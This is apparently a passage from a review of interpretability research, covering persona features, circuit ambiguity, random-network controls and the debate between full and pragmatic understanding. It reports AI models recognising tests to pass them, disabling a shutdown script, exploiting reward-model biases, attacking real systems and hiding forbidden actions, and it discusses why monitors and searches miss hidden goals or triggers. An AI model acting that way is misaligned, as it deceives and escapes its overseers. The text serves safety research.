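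They then tried similar methods on ordinary habits that OLMo 3 appeared to acquire in fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% of examples generally reduced these habits no more than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling", yet the model said "your feelings are valid" as often as before. Even deleting the bold formatting from the training data did not make the model use it less.

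Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples that the probe or the language model ranked highest reduced refusal, and adding such examples to a dataset of coding problems brought it back.

The coding problems alone produced many of the other habits, including political leanings and presenting both sides. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings it out. They have not ruled out that the habits come from slight influences spread across the whole dataset. Their experiments used LoRA and about 1% of the usual fine-tuning data, so full training might give different results.

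### Where do the persona features come from?

If fine-tuning only strengthens a character, the model must have learned it earlier. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for its origin in web text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first identified persona features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to users' attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" version of itself. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on flawed data. In the other three models, steering with randomly chosen features almost never produced misalignment.

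They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated such features. The top documents included many stories about villains, domination and harmful power. But fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning did cause it, even in other models, when a language model had turned the same content into instructions and responses. The subject matter alone was therefore not enough, and either the format or the machine-written phrasing also mattered. Wang and colleagues had likewise found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only in special cases, such as when the original model was already slightly misaligned.

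The link between the features and the web documents is only a correlation. A strong activation shows that a document resembles what a feature represents, not that the document helped create the feature. The documents also stand in for the models' real pretraining data, which the developers have not disclosed.

To establish which documents produced a persona feature, researchers would have to repeat pretraining without the suspected ones. Chen and colleagues did this for induction heads, but only for a short part of pretraining and in models with at most 160 million parameters. The retraining experiments on persona vectors and refusal used larger models that had already finished pretraining. These experiments can show which examples bring out a persona, but not how the model first learned it.

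## Which questions about internal computation remain out of reach?

Nobody has traced a persona back to the pretraining text that produced it, mainly because repeating pretraining costs so much. Cheaper computing would help, but other limits on explaining a model's internals would remain. Several explanations may fit the same experiments equally well, and tests on some prompts can't show what a model does on all the others. Some limits come from current tools and habits, which researchers can improve.

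### Two formulas for one behaviour

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (\lnot a \land b).$$

The formula on the left means "at least one, but not both", and the one on the right means "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". They have different intermediate steps but always give the same output:

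| $a, b$ | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ only | $b$ only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network's internals can sometimes show which formula it uses, although its inputs and outputs alone can't. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, ReLU($a+b$) and ReLU($a+b-1$), and subtracts twice the second from the first. Both neurons take the same values for (1, 0) as for (0, 1), so nothing in the hidden layer stands for "$a$ only", and the network must be using "at least one, but not both".

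A larger network could compute XOR in both ways and output 1 if either result is 1. Removing either pathway would leave every answer unchanged. If an explanation only has to identify a part that reproduces the behaviour by itself, both formulas would qualify.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can determine a single value for it. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, in networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux's team found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that the usual criteria also allowed more than one interpretation.

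*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a network with six components. One outputs $b$, two output $a$, two output XOR($a, b$), and one always outputs 0. The network combines all six by XOR, and because the duplicates cancel, its output is always $b$. Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 give this output on every input.

Preferring smaller circuits removes some of the ambiguity. Only five of the 16 circuits contain no smaller circuit that also works. One is the single component that outputs $b$. The other four each combine a component that outputs $a$ with one that outputs XOR($a, b$), so they recover $b$ indirectly. Choosing the smallest circuit gives a unique answer here, but it wouldn't if the network had two components that output $b$.

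### Do real language models have this problem?

A recent essay from Goodfire reports that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12-neuron groups in three smaller models to find out how much of such a group is necessary.

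The questions required two steps, such as identifying the hero of *The Lion King* and then the villain. Yavuz patched in the neurons' activations from the question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) to the final one (Scar), while patching random neurons never did.

The full group was rarely necessary, since the smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This was more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "slight" after seeing some of the results.

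*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour, because the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size. For example, 40 connections allow about a trillion circuits. If their outputs all lay between −100 and 100, and differences below 0.1 never affected the answer, those trillion circuits would share only about 2,000 meaningfully different outputs.

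### When is the ambiguity harmless?

One reply is that two explanations need not compete if they make the same predictions about every intervention we care about. Makou and colleagues found a case like this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They extracted 75 circuits using tokens that appeared at different frequencies in the training data. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, and also across repeated extractions at the same frequency.

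But connections found only in one frequency group's circuit also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common tokens also worked. Makou and colleagues call the apparent differences "phantom specialization" and conclude that the method was picking one of many interchangeable circuits.

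The differences between the circuits were visible only when the researchers kept just the connections that the method had selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, but doing so here raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences.

The ambiguity does matter when someone wants to disable a behaviour. In the network that computes XOR in both ways, deleting one pathway leaves the output unchanged, so a developer who knows only that pathway will fail to disable the behaviour. Other interventions can show that an explanation is incomplete. If we feed in (1, 1) and force "$a$ only" to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that names only the "at least one, but not both" pathway predicts 0. If we instead force "$a$ and $b$" to 0, the network again outputs 1, but an explanation that names only the other pathway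 predicts 0. Only the explanation that includes both pathways predicts both outputs correctly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves a similar result for a model that copies its input along two pathways. If removal is the only test, either pathway is an acceptable explanation, and a general preference for simplicity favors neither because the two are symmetrical. New kinds of intervention can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but never enlarge it. Non-uniqueness is therefore a limit in principle for any fixed set of tests. Researchers can keep adding tests, but in a large model they may not know which intervention would separate the remaining explanations. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than one chosen arbitrarily.

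### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

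Interpretability methods can make a similar mistake with networks whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a control:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the weights, apply the same method and record the new score. Repeat this $B$ times.
3. Calculate
$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

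If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of 100 match it, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.040.

In one test, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an early language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. The comparison measures what training added. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the tokens and survives passing through random layers.

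A third test concerned the claim that language models learn a map of the world. In a small Pythia model, a probe could predict the coordinates of places fairly well from the embeddings alone, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, significantly so by the end, which supports the claim that the model builds up some spatial information. But their improvement over random layers was much smaller than their improvement over guessing.

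Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may also find readable latents that reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* suggests that this could happen because language itself is sparse, with most concepts absent from most texts, and random layers may preserve this structure. One measurement did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they usually still responded to only one or a few.

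One can also keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose directions or activation patterns stayed at or near their random starting values. These did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and equally well at editing the model's behaviour. So high scores on these tests can't show that an SAE has learned the right parts.

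Tests that intervene on the network can also mislead. In one such test, researchers propose an algorithm and search for a mapping from its variables to the network's activations. They then swap the corresponding activations between inputs and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports success rates above 80% in randomly initialised models when the mapping could be non-linear. A powerful enough mapping can supply computation that the network lacks, just as a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly.

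A control also has to match the claim. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a small Qwen model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The preference depended on the neurons being on, but they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital, which the comparison with random neurons could not have revealed.

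Most of these false positives are a limit of current practice, and the controls often require little computation, in some cases only one extra run of the model. However, a control rules out only the alternative explanation it was designed to test, and more careful statistics cannot distinguish between two explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

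Yavuz could test every subset because each group had only 12 neurons. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have about 268 million subsets, and the number doubles with every extra neuron. A more efficient search might avoid checking them all, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that there are limits to how efficient a general method can be.

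One problem they study is deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. They prove that this is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up a transformer's feed-forward layers. Running a proposed circuit is a quick way to check it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard for shallower networks.

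Finding a network's smallest circuit is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit can require searching all the inputs. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes an answer is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons.

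These results concern the worst case, so some methods could still work well on most trained networks if training produces convenient structure, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. The results also cover only specific questions, and other useful ones are easy to answer. For example, one can quickly find all the neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another.

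A researcher can also settle for a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't work without. The empty circuit fails and the full network works, so if neurons are added one at a time, in any order, at some point a single neuron makes a failing circuit work. Binary search can find such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still include many neurons that it doesn't need.

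Adolfi and colleagues think common methods succeed partly because they find circuits of this weaker kind. ACDC, a widely used method, goes through the parts one at a time and removes each one whose removal does little harm. In Hadad and colleagues' six-component network, one circuit consists of the component that outputs $b$ and the two that output $a$. Removing either of the two breaks this circuit, because the $a$ signals no longer cancel. Removing both leaves a working circuit, but a search that tries only single removals would never find it.

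Approximate methods are fast because they don't guarantee the smallest circuit. For instance, the computation required by the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined in the model, which is manageable. But an approximate circuit may include parts that play no role, so its size is weak evidence of how complicated the real mechanism is.

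### From one prompt to the next

Suppose a model outputs $x + \text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. It returns every input up to 10 unchanged, so "it copies the input" is a perfect explanation over that range. But for an input of 15, it returns 20. The neuron responsible is inactive for all inputs up to 10, so no intervention on the active parts at those inputs would reveal it.

Language models contain many such thresholds, and a new prompt also changes where the attention heads attend. In Yavuz's experiment, the groups of neurons kept their effect when the question was reworded, but had much less effect on other two-step questions. Averaging over many prompts can produce a circuit that scores well but merges separate mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed examples of separate tasks and found a circuit that combined their mechanisms but was about as faithful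 as the circuits for each task alone. The paper proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process in similar ways, then looking for one circuit per group.

Instead of testing more examples, Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit holds throughout a region of inputs. If $f_G(z)$ is the network's output and $f_C(z)$ is the circuit's, they require

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region.}$$

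One method gives a circuit and the full network the same input, then uses neural-network verification software to check that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ across a defined set of inputs. In tests on image models, extremely small changes to the input could make circuits found by ordinary sampling stop matching the network, while the certified circuits were far more robust. No one has shown that such proofs are practical for large language models. It is also much easier to define a region of small changes around an image than the set of all questions about capital cities.

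Evidence from one prompt can't, even in principle, establish a claim about all prompts. Researchers can extend a claim to more prompts by testing or proof, but how far depends on their tools.

### When a search finds nothing

For safety, the most valuable finding would often be that a model lacks something, such as a hidden goal or a plan to deceive. A failed search is weak evidence of this unless the search would probably have found the thing if it were there.

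Korznikov and colleagues show how many features an SAE can miss. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. Each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. If real models are similar, a rare feature could easily be missing from an SAE and still affect what the model does.

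The mechanism may also be inactive during the search. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. As a rule of thumb, finding no cases in $n$ random tests gives 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$. This bound applies only to prompts like those tested, so it doesn't rule out a trigger that someone designed never to appear in a test.

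Makou and colleagues did more to support their claim of absence. To check that their method could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. The method found the difference in six models where separate tests had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. They also calculated that, depending on the model, their test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026. Their conclusion covers connections between whole components, not differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

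Few investigations of hidden goals could provide a similar check. Testing a method on a model organism can show that it detects one planted goal, but a goal that arose naturally might take another form. Better tools and more realistic model organisms would strengthen a claim that a model has no hidden goal. Ruling out a mechanism on every possible prompt would require a proof that covers all inputs, which is the hardest kind of problem in Adolfi and colleagues' analysis.

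### What would make a state a belief?

Researchers can find a state and show that it affects behaviour, but they still have to decide what to call it. Claude Opus 4.6 chose even numbers when its instructions rewarded them, and steering against its internal representation of the reward made it choose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but point out that it could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, all of which would respond to the steering in the same way.

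Such cases have been compared to that of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Additional correct answers would not have shown how he did it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found out by using questioners who did not know the answers. Hans then failed, because he had been responding to his questioners' posture. The experiment worked because the two explanations, arithmetic and reading posture, predicted different results.

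A test of whether Claude believes it is being evaluated would need the same design. Researchers would have to distinguish an internal state that represents "this is a test" from one that only tracks artificial wording. They could write a natural-sounding prompt that contains clear evidence of a test, such as a file that names the benchmark, and an artificial-sounding prompt with convincing evidence that the user is real. The state that represents the belief should be active on the first prompt but not the second, and the state that tracks wording should show the opposite pattern.

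A belief does more than follow the evidence. On functionalist accounts in philosophy, a state is a belief because it arises from many kinds of evidence, supports further inferences, and leads to different actions depending on what one wants. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but leave it at home if they want to get wet. We would therefore want to see that the same internal state affects a model's other conclusions, and that changing the model's goal changes how the state affects its behavior.

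Without that last test, beliefs and goals are easy to confuse. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its target was real, the model acknowledged much more often that the target might be real, but went ahead with the attack about as often as before. Perhaps what it wrote did not reflect a state that guided its actions. Or it may have represented the target as possibly real but given that possibility little weight compared with finishing the task. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying the stakes and the instructions separately from the evidence.

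If a model has a goal and not just a learned habit, it should also look for another way to reach that goal when its usual action is blocked. The model that flattered reward models offers some evidence of a goal, because it exploited biases it had never been trained to exploit. To tie the goal to an internal state, researchers would have to show that changing that state alone redirects the whole range of behaviour.

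An intention commits a model to a particular act and shapes the steps that lead to it. Claude's representation of "rabbit" at the end of a line of verse meets a modest version of this standard. It was active before the next line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, and when researchers replaced it, the line ended differently. This is evidence of a plan for one line, but it doesn't show that Claude has intentions that last across conversations.

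Researchers could run many of these tests with existing methods, so the lack of evidence is partly a limit of current work. Further measurement of the network cannot settle whether a state that passed all the tests would be a belief or would only function like one, because that depends on what a belief is.

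## Should researchers seek full understanding or useful partial answers?

Nobody can prove that a hidden goal is absent or say for certain that a state is a belief, and how much this matters depends on what the study of internals is for. For years, many researchers aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable components and showing how these interact to produce behaviour, as Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Olah (2023) set out the long-term hopes of Anthropic's researchers in *Interpretability Dreams* and treated superposition as the problem to solve first. Since then, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to more limited goals. Some researchers still defend the original aim, and some critics think it was never achievable.

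### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that researchers should keep seeking full understanding. Gao is the first author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, but the essay gives his personal view. He compares partial methods to debugging with print statements, which reveal a little on each run and may leave the programmer with a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's full state, and a programmer who opens one often finds several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, a model that schemes and one that doesn't may behave identically in every test, but researchers could tell them apart with a detailed view of the mechanism.

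Gao's second argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, which he expects to look very different from current models. A developer who knows why a safety method works can judge which changes would break it. Without that knowledge, the developer is like someone who fixes software by changing plausible-sounding settings until the error disappears. Gao says that many partial methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

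A commenter on the essay gives another reason to expect failure. Many safety methods find a warning signal and then train or select models to reduce it. Training a model to lower a measure of deception, for instance, may teach it to deceive in ways the measure misses. Someone who understood the mechanism behind the deception could correct the cause instead.

Researchers have little evidence on whether partial tools still work under new conditions. Ordinary probes performed well on unfamiliar jailbreaks in DeepMind's study, but that test changed only the prompts, and Gao is worried about what happens when the model changes.

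Gao also rejects the complaint that full understanding is too vague to measure. One test replaces activations with values predicted from a written description and checks whether the model still performs well. Tigges and colleagues later applied this test to single neurons. Another test, causal scrubbing, replaces the activations that a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant or interchangeable. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to start with weaker versions and tighten them.

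As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits from 2022 and 2025. The 2022 circuit, for a simple language task, contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the feed-forward layers. The 2025 circuits, from OpenAI's weight-sparse models, handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one fully in a day. But OpenAI trained those models to be easy to divide, so part of the gain comes from studying an easier model. Gao accepts that this complicates the comparison and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. His nearer goal is a fully interpretable model comparable to GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He thinks it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

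Another commenter argues that full understanding is unattainable even for a single question. A model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. A researcher could look up only the relevant detail, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Even a neuron that has stayed inactive on every input tested so far could do so. The commenter sees little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than partial methods do. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

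A mathematician in the same discussion asks whether a model's behavior might have a good mechanistic explanation on every small region of the data but none across the data as a whole. This is a realistic possibility, because some circuits work on one version of a task and fail on another.

### Measuring progress by tasks

Neel Nanda once hoped for full reverse engineering of models. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of this goal is probably dead. On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had changed its approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that incomplete understanding has already proved useful, while near-complete understanding still looks far out of reach. They don't say that ambitious work is useless or should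 stop.

Researchers who seek useful partial answers usually start from a distant goal, such as catching a model that schemes against its developers. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that stands in for the goal. A proxy task is worth using only if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail.

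Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading. The 8% is a less certain estimate of how the model would behave in real use, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and steering can have side effects. Still, Anthropic learned that its tests had stopped working without having to find out how the model recognised them.

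The DeepMind team had come to value such tasks through its work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what the remaining error meant. Nanda and colleagues learned more from practical tests, including the one in which SAE probes did worse on new prompts. SAEs also did no better than simple steering in the Sonnet 4.5 work.

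Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour doesn't require examining its internals. In one DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down before it had finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning showed confusion about how to follow conflicting instructions to finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended their investigation there, without analysing its activations.

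A proxy task can also stop tracking its goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to replace a task that no longer tracks the goal.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a broader objection. Methods that use a model's internals take extra work, yet they have to outperform simpler methods that don't. Research therefore survives if it raises the score, whether or not it produces any understanding. The paper argues that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) fail both as explanations and as monitors, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for.

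Nanda and colleagues had already answered part of this by pointing out that a task can test understanding itself. Their example is the auditing game with the model that exploited reward models' biases. Any falsifiable prediction drawn from an explanation can also test understanding.

Other critics fear that the approach will block discoveries nobody can plan. One commenter on the DeepMind essay asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team does recommend checking after a few weeks whether an exploratory project shows promise. It agrees that some researchers should simply follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But Nanda and colleagues think too many researchers already choose such work because they find it appealing. Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more freely, exploring a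 puzzling behaviour until it finds an explanation and using measurable tasks mainly to check the result at the end.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had also shifted its priorities over the previous year. It now favours research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its applied work focuses on monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that doesn't appear in their output, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

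One reason is that developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey worries that this will work less well as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown so easily because Gemini had written down its confusion, which later models may not do.

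Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computers, and have tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision, and they have to explain their findings to the public.

The available tools are not yet reliable enough for this job. In its September assessment of Claude's break-ins, Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and answers more than readings of their activations, although Lindsey expects the written reasoning to deteriorate as evidence. It would make sense to test the readings' accuracy now, while researchers can still compare them with informative text.

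Anthropic is continuing some basic research on how models think and how training generalises. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. To predict the effects of training, the team needs to know what a model learns from its training examples, and they can't tell that from the examples alone. The research on thinking describes models at several levels of abstraction. The J-space and emotion studies fit this description because they explain behaviour through the concepts a model represents and leave most of the underlying circuits unexplained.

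### Are models too complex to explain this way?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the mechanistic programme rests on a mistaken assumption. They compare large models to the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking every molecule. Complex systems have huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and scientists usually study their large-scale patterns. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can understand may fill a paragraph. They argue that if so short a description captured the model's behaviour, nobody would have needed such a large model. Compression also discards unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

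They also cite disappointing results. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to other kinds in a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

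The argument from size is strongest against trying to explain a whole model. An explanation of one computation can be far shorter than the weights, because much of the model may play little part in it. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, could study a model's addition neurons without explaining the rest. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. The "Colorado" neuron, for example, also responds to tornadoes.

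Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that nobody has shown that models reason in ways a person could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite assumption, that neural networks contain implicit explanations researchers can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis, and existing work supports it for some simple tasks. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* treats such findings as reason to believe that engineers can make the most advanced systems understandable, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Cammarata's audit of neurons would strengthen the case if others confirmed it, but researchers could understand individual neurons and still not understand the whole model.

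In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns on interpretability to be "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes such judgments. It credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers. It also credits the discovery of register tokens, which give a model extra space for internal information, with improving image models. Both discoveries improved performance, which is distinct from safety.

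Safety examples from Anthropic's audits, such as the Sonnet 4.5 result and the faulty translations behind Claude's Russian replies, are evidence against the claim that studying internals brings no returns. But these two investigations used a steering vector and descriptions of whole activations, and neither needed a circuit. This partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, who recommend representation engineering, in which researchers find and adjust patterns of activity that stand for concepts such as honesty. They think developers can make models safer this way without first understanding the mechanisms.

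### Methods before definitions

In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) object that researchers invent methods first and only later ask what an explanation is, whom it should help and how to tell whether it succeeds.

To document this, the researchers had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included user studies. About 31% concerned concept-based explanations, including SAEs, 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability, and 2% concerned data attribution. These figures are rough, because the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, and a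 12% error rate could easily distort a share as small as 11%.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 76% found them at least moderately helpful, but 44% had trouble knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. People may therefore feel helped by explanations that are wrong.

One reply is that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that improving predictions gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, and that explanation methods have no comparable signal. DeepMind's proxy tasks are meant to supply one.

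Moshkovitz and colleagues aim this criticism mainly at methods that promise to help users, and exempt research whose main purpose is scientific understanding. An account of how a model adds two numbers can succeed even if nobody uses it, but a reading meant to tell a monitor whether Claude suspects it is being tested succeeds only if it leads to better decisions.

### Disagreements that evidence can settle, and others

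Some of these disputes depend on facts that researchers could discover. Gao expects small models to reveal patterns that make larger ones easier to explain. If they don't, and the number of neurons needed for each token keeps growing as it did in the Gemma 3 family, full understanding will look less plausible. Researchers could also test how long tools based on partial understanding keep working, by developing a monitoring or steering procedure on one model and applying it unchanged to several successors. People who disagree about the purpose of the field could still accept the results.

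Researchers also disagree about what they want explanations for. Guaranteeing that a model has no hidden goal requires something close to full understanding. The DeepMind team prefers questions about particular incidents, such as whether a model that put a security flaw into code was scheming or confused. A partial explanation may be enough to answer these, and the earlier results on failed searches suggest that evidence of a specific fault is much easier to find than proof that a model has no faults.

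One commenter on the DeepMind essay complained that much of AI safety research no longer aims to solve the whole problem. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can reduce the risk substantially. They disagree partly about how hard it will be to make future systems safe, a question that experiments on current models can inform but not settle.

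The choice also depends on how much time researchers expect to have. Nanda and colleagues favour partial methods partly because AGI may arrive fairly soon, in which case they expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current models. One of Gao's supporters would call an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with AI doing much of the work. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Twenty months later, his company's interpretability team was prioritising work that would be useful within 18 months. Even a well-reasoned plan that begins with an interpretable GPT-1 doesn't fit that schedule.
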